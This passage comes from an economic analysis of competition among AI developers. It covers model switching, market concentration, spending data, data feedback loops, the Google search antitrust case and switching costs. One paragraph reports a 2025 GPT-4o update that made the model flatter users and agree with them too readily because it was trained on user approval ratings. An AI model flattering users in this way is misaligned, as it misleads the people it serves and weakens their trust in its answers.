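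Use of each new model jumped and then steadied within a few weeks. Claude 3.7 drew its users mainly from its predecessor, Claude 3.5, with no obvious change in use of OpenAI, DeepSeek or Meta models. The two Google models did not visibly reduce use of other models, which suggests that they brought new use to the marketplace. Claude 3.7 was used more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemini solved more problems on a coding test (72.9%, against 60.4% for Claude without its reasoning mode) and cost less ($1.25 per million input tokens, against $3). However, Google was limiting the number of requests to a free trial version of Gemini for part of that time.

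The study can't rule out that something else changed on the same days as the releases, such as a large app joining OpenRouter. The marketplace's growth also hides losses of share. Daily use rose about fivefold in those three months, so a model whose use stayed flat lost about four-fifths of its share. That is a serious loss for a careful developer competing over relative revenue.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to all of 2025 and added data from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The releases it studied followed the same two patterns, with new Claude models replacing older ones and fast, cheap models mostly adding new use. One of these cheap models, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, displaced Anthropic's models as the most used for programming, although it was not the most capable.

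Demirer and colleagues also measured the quality of the models people chose for each kind of work, on an index where the best model scored just above 70. Programmers' choices averaged 51 and translators' 32, and about 90% of all tokens came from models that scored around 60 or less. Most use at that time therefore went to models well below the frontier.

They also calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Several kinds of use, including programming, scored between 3,000 and 5,000, about what two or three equal firms would score. Translation scored close to 8,000, although translators chose the weakest models and paid only about 17 cents per million input tokens. If demand for the best model caused concentration, programming should have been more concentrated than translation.

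The market as a whole was much less concentrated than any one use, because different developers led in different uses. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports that the index for the whole market fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years, which is like going from about two equal firms to about five. In the 2026 version of their study, for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Demirer and colleagues still report that no single model dominates.

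OpenRouter's users are a small and unusual part of the market. Most build apps, and much of their use is programming and role-play. The data leave out ChatGPT's own users and large buyers such as the coding tool Cursor. People who choose a marketplace for its easy switching probably change models more readily than the average company, so it is more telling that many of them kept using older models after better ones appeared. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* calls this surprising. One explanation is that switching models is harder than it seems.

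### How many customers use several models

Fradkin found that four popular apps each used a mix of models, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong second to Claude in the two coding apps. Among companies on Azure, the share that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to almost 50% two years later. Most of them still sent over 90% of their use to a single model, which Demirer and colleagues took to mean that companies try out second models without relying on them. Since OpenAI made nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time, the Azure figures are weak evidence of how companies divide their spending between developers.

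*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites a survey in which 11% of corporate teams changed their model provider within a year, while 66% moved to a newer model from the same provider. It concludes that companies add suppliers but rarely replace them. Yet OpenAI's share of corporate spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025. Since so few teams switch, most of that drop must have come from new spending going disproportionately to Anthropic and Google. A developer that falls behind in a growing market can therefore miss most of the growth even if it keeps its customers.

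Multihoming can also happen within one job. Ramp sells a router, which sends each request to a suitable model. In Ramp's example, a cheap model handled 58 steps of a coding job and OpenAI's more capable Sol model handled only the last five. The better model was still necessary, but it brought in revenue on only those five steps.

### How usage responds to price and quality

Comparing different models gives a misleading estimate of how many customers a developer loses when its model gets 1% worse or 1% more expensive, because better models usually cost more and also attract more use. In such a comparison, Demirer and colleagues found that a 1% higher price was associated with only 0.55% less use.

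They then compared companies that host the same open model, so quality was nearly identical and only price and service differed. In 32,539 daily observations, a 1% higher price went with 1.11% less use, give or take about 0.4 points. Some of that response comes from OpenRouter's software, which sends more requests to cheaper hosts when customers let it choose. Total AI use should respond less to price, since customers who leave one host usually go to another. The study has no comparable estimate for quality.

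*State of AI* (2026) analyses 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic and concludes that overall demand responds weakly to price and that companies with critical tasks will pay more for a better model. Its evidence includes heavy use of expensive models, so it probably understates the response to price, for the same reason as the 0.55 figure.

Recent spending data suggest that token use rises by about 1% for each 1% fall in price. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that the average price per million tokens fell 21% in October 2026, while its customers' AI spending rose 1.65%. If token spending moved in step with total AI spending, the volume of tokens rose by about 29%, or 1.07% for each 1% fall in price. Some of that increase would have happened without the fall in price, and part of the fall in price came from customers moving to cheaper models.

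If the response of demand to price is near 1, selling more tokens brings in little extra money. At 1.11, a developer has to cut its price by about 8% to sell 10% more, so its revenue rises by only 1%. At 2, which is plausible for a single developer with close competitors, revenue rises by about 5%. Either way, the developer earns much less from extra chips than Epoch AI's formula for the reinvestment loop implies.

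### Which suppliers American companies pay

Ramp's monthly AI Index gives the share of Ramp's business customers that pay each AI supplier. The figures below are as Ramp first published them. The October 2025 figures come from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025), the April figures from VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026), the August figures from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), and the September figures from *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*.

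| Month | Pay Anthropic | Pay OpenAI | Pay any AI supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% | 44.8% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% | 50.6% |
| August 2026 | 43.8% | 39.8% | about 55% |
| September 2026 | 43.8% | 40.6% | 55.9% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% | 56.8% |

Anthropic passed OpenAI in share of companies in April 2026, and its lead has since grown from 2.1 to 4.2 points. Ramp has revised its older figures, and Freedom Bunker reports that the revised series already had OpenAI at 40.6% and Anthropic at 16.6% in October 2025. OpenAI's apparent rise since April may therefore be partly due to the change in measurement, and the revision may also have changed the month in which Anthropic took the lead. In both versions, Anthropic gained about 30 points in a year, while OpenAI's share stayed roughly the same.

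Anthropic could gain customers without companies leaving OpenAI. The shares of companies paying OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of companies paid for any AI, so at least 28.6%, or half of those buying AI, must have paid both. *Anthropic's breakout month* (Kharazian, 2026) put the overlap at 16% earlier in the year and 8% a year before that. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, thought companies might be giving different tools to different teams, or trying a second supplier before settling on one. So far the overlap has grown, which favours the first explanation.

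First-time buyers seem to concentrate more on the leading developer than existing customers do. *The Great AI Switching*, an unofficial website that credits its data to Ramp, reports that Anthropic's share of companies buying AI for the first time rose from 13% in March 2024 to 65% in February 2026, while OpenAI's fell from 82% to 32%. If those figures are right, new customers concentrate on whichever developer is currently most popular, while existing customers add it to what they have. But only about one in a hundred Ramp companies now becomes a new AI customer each month, which limits how much a developer can gain from first-time buyers.

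Ramp finds that 1% of businesses account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of them are technology, finance and technical-service firms backed by venture capital. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that Ramp's sample covers more than 85,000 companies, so the 1% would be around 850. In October the top 1% of firms spent a median of $10,200 per employee per month, compared with $16.32 at the median company.

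These heavy spenders want good models for hard work. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and the two developers' top models took 69.5% of spending. Those models accounted for only 45% of tokens in Ramp's August update, after companies began setting cheaper models as the default. On those figures, a token from a top model costs almost three times as much as one from a cheaper model, so spending is much more concentrated on the best models than use is.

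Ramp's customers are not typical of American business. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of a US Census Bureau survey, found that 18% of US firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, less than half the share that Ramp reported for October. The index records whether a company pays for AI but not how much it spends, as The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) points out. It also misses free tools and employees' own subscriptions. According to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026), the index counts card and invoice payments, so a company that buys Claude through Amazon's cloud may appear only as Amazon's customer. The sample has also grown quickly, from more than 50,000 companies in May, and the companies added since may differ from the earlier ones.

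Ramp has commercial interests too. Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026), an article hostile to the AI boom, names ten Ramp investors, including Coatue and Founders Fund, that also put money into Anthropic's $30 billion round of February 2026. These investors would gain from figures that make Anthropic look good, while Ramp's router business gains when companies use several models. But Ramp's recent posts stress falling prices and stalled spending, which is bad news for Anthropic's investors, so any bias is not obvious from what Ramp publishes.

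The same article cites the data firm YipitData, which found that Anthropic's top 1% of customers generated 46% of its revenue in August 2026, up from 25% a year earlier. This is lower than Ramp's 80%, but the two firms count different customers, and both find that a small group provides much of the revenue.

### How far behind is too far?

No study has measured how revenue responds when one developer's model falls slightly behind another's, but prices give a rough substitute. Across 152 models in December 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that price was about 3.9% higher for each extra point on their quality index. The best score had risen by about 20 points a year since late 2022. If a lagging developer has to cut its price in line with that pattern to keep its customers, its revenue falls as follows.

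| Lag behind the best model | Points behind | Price cut, and loss of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 24 days | 1.3 | 5% |
| 60 days | 3.3 | 12% |
| 120 days | 6.6 | 23% |
| 180 days | 9.9 | 32% |
| 1 year | 20 | 54% |

Prices in the study also varied enormously between models of the same quality, so these figures are averages across the market, not estimates of what any one developer would lose.

The lag of 14 to 24 days from a 10% compute penalty would reduce revenue by 3% to 5% through lower quality. Having 10% fewer chips for serving customers would reduce it by perhaps another 1% to 5%, if the price elasticity of demand is between 1.11 and 2. The total loss would be 4% to 10%, so the earlier guess that 10% fewer chips mean about 10% less revenue is at the upper end of what the demand evidence supports. This range is also below the loss of about 12% at which a standalone developer's gap would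 start to grow without limit.

The heaviest users may react more sharply than these averages suggest. Freedom Bunker reports that token spending on Anthropic among Ramp's customers fell 13% in September 2026, soon after the period of weaker model quality. The share of companies paying Anthropic hardly changed, so the average paying customer must have spent less. Price cuts explain part of the fall, and Ramp customers' spending on Anthropic rose 0.5% the next month.

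Customers therefore do not concentrate on the single best model when the leading models are only weeks apart, but they come closer to doing so when the others lag by four to six months. A 32% loss of revenue would have cost Anthropic $5.2 billion in the first half of 2026, more than half of its research and development budget. The critical lag is probably shorter for hard programming work. A developer that exceeded that lag could lose much of its revenue within a quarter or two, because a few firms provide most of the money.

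## Does user data entrench a leader, as a court found in Google search?

When customers leave a lagging developer, it loses revenue and also their questions, corrections and complaints, which it could have used to improve its next model. If that data matters enough, the developer also learns more slowly than its rival, which adds to the reinvestment loop. A US court concluded in 2024 that user data had helped Google keep its hold on web search, and this is the most thoroughly documented case of the effect.

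### When learning from users gives a lasting lead

Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, distinguishes across-user learning from within-user learning. In across-user learning, data from all customers improves the product for everyone, which attracts more customers. In within-user learning, a customer's history improves the product for that customer alone. Only across-user learning gives the firm with the most users a better product to offer new customers. Within-user learning, as when an assistant remembers past conversations, mainly makes existing customers slower to leave.

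*Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) models competition between firms that learn in both ways. Learning from data raises what customers are willing to pay, whereas experience in Cabral and Riordan's model lowers a seller's costs. The size of a firm's advantage depends on the shape of the learning curve. If a product stops improving after data from the first million users, a leader with 90 million users has no data advantage over a follower with 6 million, but a large one over a start-up with ten thousand.

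In *Is knowledge power?*, written for the consultancy Oxera, the same economists list seven factors that decide whether such an advantage lasts. Besides the learning curve and the kind of learning, the factors are how much the data adds to a product that already works, how fast it goes out of date, whether rivals can buy similar data, whether they can copy the resulting improvements, and how quickly the firm can build what it learns into the product. A smart thermostat does poorly on several of these, since it learns a household's habits within days and those habits do little to improve the product for other households.

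In *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (2019), Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues found that Amazon's sales forecasts for a product improved as its sales history lengthened, though by less and less. Adding more products to the data did not improve the forecasts.

Hagiu and Wright think that in most cases people "grossly overestimate the advantage that data confers". They also warn in *Data-enabled learning: policy implications* that forcing a leader to share its data can leave customers worse off, partly because a firm has less incentive to cut prices to win users if it must share what it learns from those users with its rivals.

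### A model in which data tips the market

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, applied the idea to AI developers in January 2026. In their model, customers prefer more capable models, each answer gives the developer some training data, and the data loses value with age. They call the loop a data flywheel, and derive this condition for the market to tip towards one firm:

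*θ (1 − 1/N) × γ (1 − α) × ηQ / (μD) > δ*

The first term measures how strongly customers move to a better model, where *θ* is their sensitivity to quality and *N* is the number of firms. The second measures how much more capable a model gets with more data. In the third, *η* is the data gained per unit of use, *Q* is the amount of use, *μ* is the rate at which data goes stale and *D* is the stock of data. On the right, *δ* is the force that pulls the firms back together.

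Zhang and Zhang then simulated four equal firms and gave one of them 10% more data. When the ratio *η/μ* was below about 1.5, the advantage faded and the firms ended up with equal shares. Above 1.5, the firm with more data eventually took the whole market.

This is a theoretical result, and the mathematics behind it is shaky. The data stock is steady when new data just replaces what goes stale, and *ηQ/(μD)* is then exactly 1. With Zhang and Zhang's own baseline values, the left side comes to about 1.6 and the right side to 0.6. The formula therefore implies that the market tips however fast the data ages, but their simulation puts the threshold at 1.5. The paper is also inconsistent about *δ*, which steadies the market in the formula but elsewhere makes a laggard's model lose value faster, pushing the firms apart.

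They also did not measure where real developers stand relative to the threshold, and they chose the baseline ratio of 1.2 so that it would fall below it. Their model gives data and "algorithmic overhead" a combined weight of 65% in producing capability. All the data in the model comes from customers, but real developers start with a huge body of public text that followers can also collect.

### How Google's search data became an advantage

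In *United States v. Google*, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general web search. By 2020, Google handled almost 90% of US queries and Microsoft's Bing about 6%. Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and nineteen times as many on phones.

For each search, Google records which result people click, whether they soon return to the results page, and what they search for next. One of its ranking systems, Navboost, stores which pages people chose for each query over the previous thirteen months. Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as much data.

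The difference matters most for rare queries. Suppose people who type a certain query choose page A 30% of the time and page B 20% of the time, and a search engine has to learn this from clicks. If Google sees the query 90 times, its estimate for page A will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, and it has a fair chance of ranking the pages correctly. Bing might see the query six times, with a typical error of about 19 points, and would be close to guessing. For a query ten thousand times as common, both errors are below 0.2 points, and Google's extra data helps very little. There are also many rare queries. Of 3.7 million distinct search phrases compared at the trial, 93% had appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

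Google secured this volume partly through contracts that made it the default search engine. In 2021 it paid $26.3 billion for this placement, mostly to phone makers, mobile carriers and browser companies. About half of US queries came through defaults covered by these contracts, and another fifth through Chrome browsers that people had installed themselves. Mehta found that the contracts denied rivals the queries they needed to improve. Google's larger revenue then helped it outbid them for the next round of contracts. The exclusive contracts broke the law, but a company may lawfully win a large share with a better product.

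At trial, Google disputed how much the data mattered. Its expert witness, the computer scientist Edward Fox, described an experiment in which Google retrained parts of its ranking system on roughly as much user data as Bing has. The resulting drop in quality was only a small part of the gap between the two search engines, which suggests that Bing is worse mostly for reasons other than having less data. But Google ran the test for its own defence, and the test left in place the other parts of its search engine that years of user data had helped to build. Mehta still found that user data improves results at every stage of search.

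Independent studies support parts of both positions. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2022) compared Google with Cliqz, a small German search engine. Cliqz's results were about as good as Google's when it had enough data on a query, and the overall gap came from rare queries. *Search Engines and Data Retention* (Chiou and Tucker, 2017) examined periods when search companies shortened how long they stored past searches, and found little sign that accuracy suffered. Old data on common queries seems to add little to search quality.

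### The remedies and the appeals

On 2 September 2025, Mehta ordered Google to share part of its search index and some of its user data with qualified competitors, and to supply them with search results for a limited time. He refused the Justice Department's request to make Google sell Chrome. Google may no longer sign exclusive contracts for its search engine, Chrome or its Gemini assistant, but it may still pay for default placement. In December 2025, Mehta limited default contracts to one year.

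Generative AI, meaning models that write text or make images, explains much of this restraint. Mehta thought its developers had more money and better technology than any traditional search rival in years, so he was reluctant to redesign a market that was already changing. He also wanted to stop Google from repeating its search strategy with Gemini, and allowed AI developers to qualify for the shared data.

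Mehta's decision also contains evidence that newer methods need less data. Google trained a recent ranking model, RankEmbedBERT, on about a hundredth of the data it used for earlier ones, and it gives better results, especially for rare queries. It still learns from clicks and human ratings, and Mehta required Google to share the model's training data.

Nobody has yet seen how the sharing affects rivals. At a hearing on 30 October 2026, Mehta expressed concern about delays in preparing the shared data and results, Koenig (2026) reports in *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*. Google objects that the enforcers' plans go beyond the order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. The technical committee that oversees the sharing told Mehta in November that AI companies could receive Google's results while Google blocked their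 use for grounding, Koenig writes in *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (2026). Grounding means giving a model search results to base its answer on, and it is probably the use AI companies would want most.

Both sides have appealed. Google argues that it won by competing on merit, which it says antitrust law never forbids (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the verdict but also to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. The states argue that without such a ban, Google can use the profits of its past conduct to buy future defaults (Dreid, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, 2026). The court will hear the case in January 2027 (Perlman, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, 2026).

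### Why people stay with Google

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment with US desktop users to test how much of Google's share depends on quality. They asked some Google users to actively choose a search engine, paid others to use Bing for two weeks, and changed the default to Bing for a third group.

Asking people to choose raised Bing's market share by only 1.1 percentage points, so the effort of switching explains little. Among those who accepted payment to try Bing, 33% preferred to keep using it afterwards because it was better than they had expected. People who refused the payment were probably more attached to Google, so the figure for all users would be lower. Many in the third group stayed with Bing, which suggests they gave little attention to which search engine they were using.

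The January 2026 version of the study estimates that Bing's share would double if people knew how good each engine was and chose freely between them, though Google would still keep most of the market. In a summary for ProMarket, a website on competition policy, the team explains that Google is better than Bing, but by less than users think. They also estimate that Google's click data would add little to Bing's share, which fits Google's experiment better than it fits the government's case.

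User data thus seems to explain only part of Google's position, alongside habit, mistaken beliefs about quality and paid defaults. AI developers could also benefit from all of these, so a comparison with Google has to cover more than data.

### Where AI models differ from search

Rare requests are less of a problem for an AI model than for a search engine. Navboost only has click data for queries people have already made. A language model can answer new questions because it has learned general patterns from text. For rare tasks, such as fixing a program written for an obscure machine, a developer can often hire specialists to write examples. Search data matters to AI developers mainly when their models need current information from the web. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified in April 2025 that OpenAI was still years away from answering 80% of queries with its own search technology,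 and that Google had declined to sell it access to search results.

Feedback from chatbots is also harder to use than feedback from search. Nearly every search yields a signal, because the user either clicks a result or doesn't, while few people rate a chatbot's answer. *Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) found that up to 30% of chats contain indirect feedback, such as a user rephrasing the question or pointing out an error. But a person who asks a chatbot to explain a contract often cannot tell whether the explanation is right. Programming gives clearer signals, because the programmer keeps or deletes the code and tests pass or fail.

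Many business customers don't let developers learn from their data. OpenAI stopped training on API data by default in March 2023. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking individual users to let it train on their chats and coding sessions, and extended data storage from 30 days to five years for those who agreed. The change did not apply to business customers. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by use, probably mostly businesses, so much of its most valuable use adds little or no training data. Google had no such limit when it learned from searches.

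Developers can also replace user data with synthetic data, which models generate. A model can write a million programming problems and attempt them, and a computer can check the answers without any customers. A follower can train on the answers of a leader's model and pick up part of what the leader learned from its users. Hagiu and Wright ask whether rivals can copy the improvements a firm makes using customer data. AI followers can do this more easily than rival search engines can, although leaders try to prevent it.

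The two markets are most alike in the role of defaults. A Google executive testified in 2025 that the company pays Samsung to install Gemini on its phones, and Google can promote Gemini in Chrome and on Android. Apple announced in January 2026 that its next models, including those behind Siri, would build on Gemini, but it said that requests would run on its devices and its own servers, so Google should learn little from them. A careful developer without phones or browsers could lose ordinary users to these defaults even if its model were equally good. Contracts that tie business customers to a supplier are a different problem, because they lock customers in without relying on user data.

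### What usage data has done for AI models

The clearest published case for the value of usage data is OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected prompts that customers had typed into a test page and added some written by contractors. The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts. For about 33,000, they ranked several answers, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to score answers. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

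Real requests helped a great deal, but the team needed only tens of thousands of them, fewer than a developer with a modest number of customers receives in a day. The benefit of more data seems to level off early, at least for teaching a model to follow instructions.

The coding tool Cursor has a feature called Tab that suggests the next change to a program, and the company trains it on a large volume of data about whether programmers accept the suggestions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) reports that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. After this training, a new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The company measured its own product and did not test how large the gain would have been with a tenth of the users. Tab also does one narrow task with clear feedback, so the result may not carry over to general models.

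User feedback can also make a model worse. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the update made it flatter people and agree with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. A developer that relies on user approval may need to spend more on safety work to correct such problems.

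Developers with few users have built strong models. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning before its chatbot became popular, largely on problems whose answers a computer could check. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had also learned from the output of OpenAI's models. If so, some of OpenAI's data advantage passed to a competitor.

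Large audiences have not guaranteed a lead either. Meta's assistant had a billion monthly users in May 2025, yet Meta's models did not lead the field. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users that October, far more than Claude, yet Anthropic still passed OpenAI in its share of Ramp's business customers. This makes a strong data flywheel unlikely, because it should have favoured the companies with the largest audiences. But these companies differed in many ways besides data, so the comparison cannot show that data is useless.

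### How much does data add to the feedback?

Data feedback can be added to the reinvestment loop in the same terms. For any one generation,

*added feedback = quality-to-use × data-to-quality × share of learning that comes from users*

The earlier example assumed that a 1% worse model earns 5% less revenue, and use might fall by a similar amount. The nearest available figure for how model quality responds to data is the scaling-law elasticity of 0.18. It may fit user data poorly, because a corrected mistake can teach a model more than a page of ordinary text. Developers do not publish how much of their models' learning comes from users.

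The table adds this to a feedback strength of 0.65, the middle of the estimate for a developer that depends on its own customers.

| Share of learning from users | Added feedback | Total feedback strength | Long-run lag from a 10% safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.65 | 69 days |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.70 | 79 days |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.74 | 92 days |
| 25% | 0.23 | 0.88 | 192 days |
| 40% | 0.36 | 1.01 | no limit |

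A share of 5% to 10% seems the most reasonable guess for a general model. The limits on business data, the early flattening in OpenAI's experiment and the success of developers with few users are all reasons to doubt a higher one. Data feedback would then add 0.05 to 0.1 to a standalone developer's feedback strength, bringing it to about 0.55 to 0.9. The long-run lag would be roughly 10 to 23 days longer than with reinvestment alone.

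The share of learning that comes from users could be much higher for products that learn from one kind of work, such as code completion. It could also rise across products if developers run out of new public text, or if models begin to learn continuously from the long tasks they do for customers. A developer whose reinvestment loop was at 0.8 would pass 1 if a little over a fifth of its models' learning came from users. A careful developer in that position could lose ground if strict privacy rules cut its supply of user data, even if it gave up no compute for safety.

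## How hard is it for customers to switch to another model?

A lagging developer loses revenue and user data only if its customers leave or send new work elsewhere. Switching requires engineers to rewrite instructions, managers to sign new contracts, and staff to learn another tool. The more work this takes, the longer a developer keeps its customers after falling behind, and the harder it is to win customers from a rival.

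### Low prices first, high prices later

Paul Klemperer worked out the basic theory in *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987). Suppose two developers have equally good models, each spends $1,000 a year to serve a customer, and switching developers costs the customer $300. In the second year the current developer can charge up to $1,300, because a customer who left for a rival charging $1,000 would save nothing. Both developers foresee this, so in the first year each will charge as little as $700 to win the customer. Ignoring interest, the customer pays $2,000 over the two years, the same as with no switching cost.

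Farrell and Klemperer (2006) survey this research in *Coordination and Lock-In* and conclude that such contests for future customers can adequately replace ordinary competition and are sometimes fiercer. They also think that firms make their products incompatible too often, because incompatibility tends to be more profitable, especially for a dominant firm with many existing customers.

Switching costs protect whichever developer the customer chose first. If an equally good model comes out a month after the customer has signed, its developer has to charge $300 less than the current supplier to win that customer.

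*Dynamic Competition with Switching Costs* (Farrell and Shapiro, 1988) shows how the leader can still lose market share. Suppose it has 100 old customers, must charge everyone the same price, and faces a rival charging $1,000. If it charges $1,300, it earns $30,000 more from its old customers than it would at $1,000, but every new customer goes to the rival. Each new customer is worth $300 the following year, so matching the rival's price pays only if it wins more than 100 of them. In the model, the firms keep swapping roles, with one earning more from its old customers while the other wins the new ones.

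AI developers still have many new customers to compete for, and their prices fit the early stage of this theory. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September 2026, after OpenAI made a fivefold cut in July, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* expects the later stage to follow, because customers' use is still partly subsidised and public investors will want profits. Developers can also avoid the leader's dilemma by giving new customers private discounts.

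### What ties a customer to one developer

To switch models, almost every business customer has to redo its prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to do a job. It has usually written them around how one model behaves and tuned its tests to that model's typical mistakes. But new models arrive so often that customers do much of this work anyway. Yeni Şafak reports from the prospectus that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. A company that moves to a newer Claude model has to rerun its tests, and it can put a rival's model through the same tests with little extra work.

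Compatible interfaces further reduce the work of switching. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting AI systems to a company's tools and data, so the company can reuse the same connection with another developer's model. Routers let a programmer change models by changing a name in a request. On the developer platform Vercel, open models' share of text traffic rose from 13% in April 2026 to more than half in August, although Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending.

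Chat assistants that remember past conversations create a different obstacle to switching, since a new assistant starts out knowing nothing about the user. Users can remove part of this obstacle through memory import, which means asking the old assistant to write out what it has stored and giving the text to the new one. This transfers facts and preferences, but not the old conversations, shared projects or connected accounts.

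Large companies also check how a supplier stores and protects data before they let staff use its products. Cloud marketplaces shorten that step. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that Anthropic says selling through Amazon, Google and Microsoft helps it reach customers who already use their services. Its competitors can sell the same way, so a company can often change models without taking on a new supplier. Data rules can also drive customers away. Mowshowitz lists data-retention issues with Anthropic's Fable model among the company's difficulties in the third quarter of 2026.

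AI developers' most deliberate attempt to raise switching costs is to place their own engineers, known as forward deployed engineers, inside customers' businesses to build systems around their needs. Barron's estimated in November 2026, from LinkedIn data and recent acquisitions, that OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 800 of these engineers, most of them hired within a year. An analyst at the investment firm Activant Capital told Barron's that the companies were grabbing land, and that "the land is operational dependency". OpenAI's deployment company has more than $4 billion from outside investors, and Anthropic's has $1.5 billion.

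That is still a small force. Anthropic alone has more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the past year, according to Sacra's profile of Anthropic for investors (2026). If all 800 engineers worked for Anthropic, there would be one for every fifteen such customers. Even so few engineers can still matter, because Anthropic's five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue. The developers are also training consultants to do similar work. Anthropic has committed $100 million to train 10,000 deployment engineers by the end of 2027, including staff from Accenture and Deloitte.

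### What the contracts require

Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers without a long-term commitment, and its prospectus says that customers may reduce their use or end their contracts with limited or no notice. Kahn reports that the company has been moving businesses to multi-year deals they can't cancel, which offer cheaper tokens in return for a fixed minimum spend.

A minimum spending commitment can shut out rivals for a while. Suppose a customer promises to spend $1 million with one developer this year and has used $700,000 by autumn. It owes the remaining $300,000 either way, so a rival's model has to compete with one that is in effect free until that money is used up.

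Such deals do not yet cover much of Anthropic's sales. According to Sacra, the company's revenue under contract but not yet earned rose 28% between June and September 2026, to $13.8 billion, while its quarterly revenue rose 47%. The contracted total therefore equaled about eleven weeks of sales, down from about twelve, and Anthropic will collect some of it only in later years.

Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. This doesn't necessarily show loyalty, because the figure would be the same if customers responsible for half of the original spending had left and the rest had increased theirs eighteenfold. Customers can also spend less without switching. An early Anthropic investor told Axios that companies were starting to notice how large their Claude bills were (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash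 before IPO*, 2026).

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic switched off its top models for everyone because it had no other way to comply in time with an order to block foreign nationals. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the software company Avantra, told ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) that prepared teams barely noticed and everyone else scrambled. In a poll of 500 US executives by the automation company Zapier, 47% said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off service overnight. An overnight shutoff is harder to handle than a planned switch, and Zapier may have a commercial interest in the result because it sells software that connects other companies' products.

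### Experience that works with only one model

A company that runs a product on a developer's model learns where that model fails and how best to instruct it. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, which they revised in November 2026, treat this experience as a switching cost. In their model, a company adapts one developer's model in the first period and can move to a new competitor's in the second. Experience makes the old model cheaper to adapt, but whatever the first developer has published, such as model weights and tools, makes the competitor's model cheaper to adapt too. If both developers charge the same in the second period, the company stays when

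*learning per unit of use × first-period use ≥ openness*

where openness measures how much the published material lowers the cost of adaptation.

With the settings from one of their charts, a developer that charges its high fee and publishes as much as possible earns 24.8 in the first period, and then the company leaves. If the developer cuts openness from 0.55 to 0.32, the company uses the model less and the developer earns only 21.1, but the company stays and pays another 15.0. Charging a low fee from the start also keeps the company, but earns only 25.9 in total. The low fee is best only when learning is stronger, because the extra use then builds enough experience to make up for the discount.

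OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about their main models. With openness set to zero and the other settings unchanged, switching to a competitor's model would pay only if it brought the company about 10% more revenue per use.

Xu and colleagues assume that the two models are equally capable and that the company ignores how today's choice will make switching harder later. A company that thought ahead would demand a discount or, like Cursor, build its product on several developers' models. In an extension where part of the company's experience carries over to a new model, the first developer finds it harder to keep the company as a customer. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring how much carries over by giving teams different amounts of practice with one model and comparing their costs on new tasks.

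### Has competition moved to applications?

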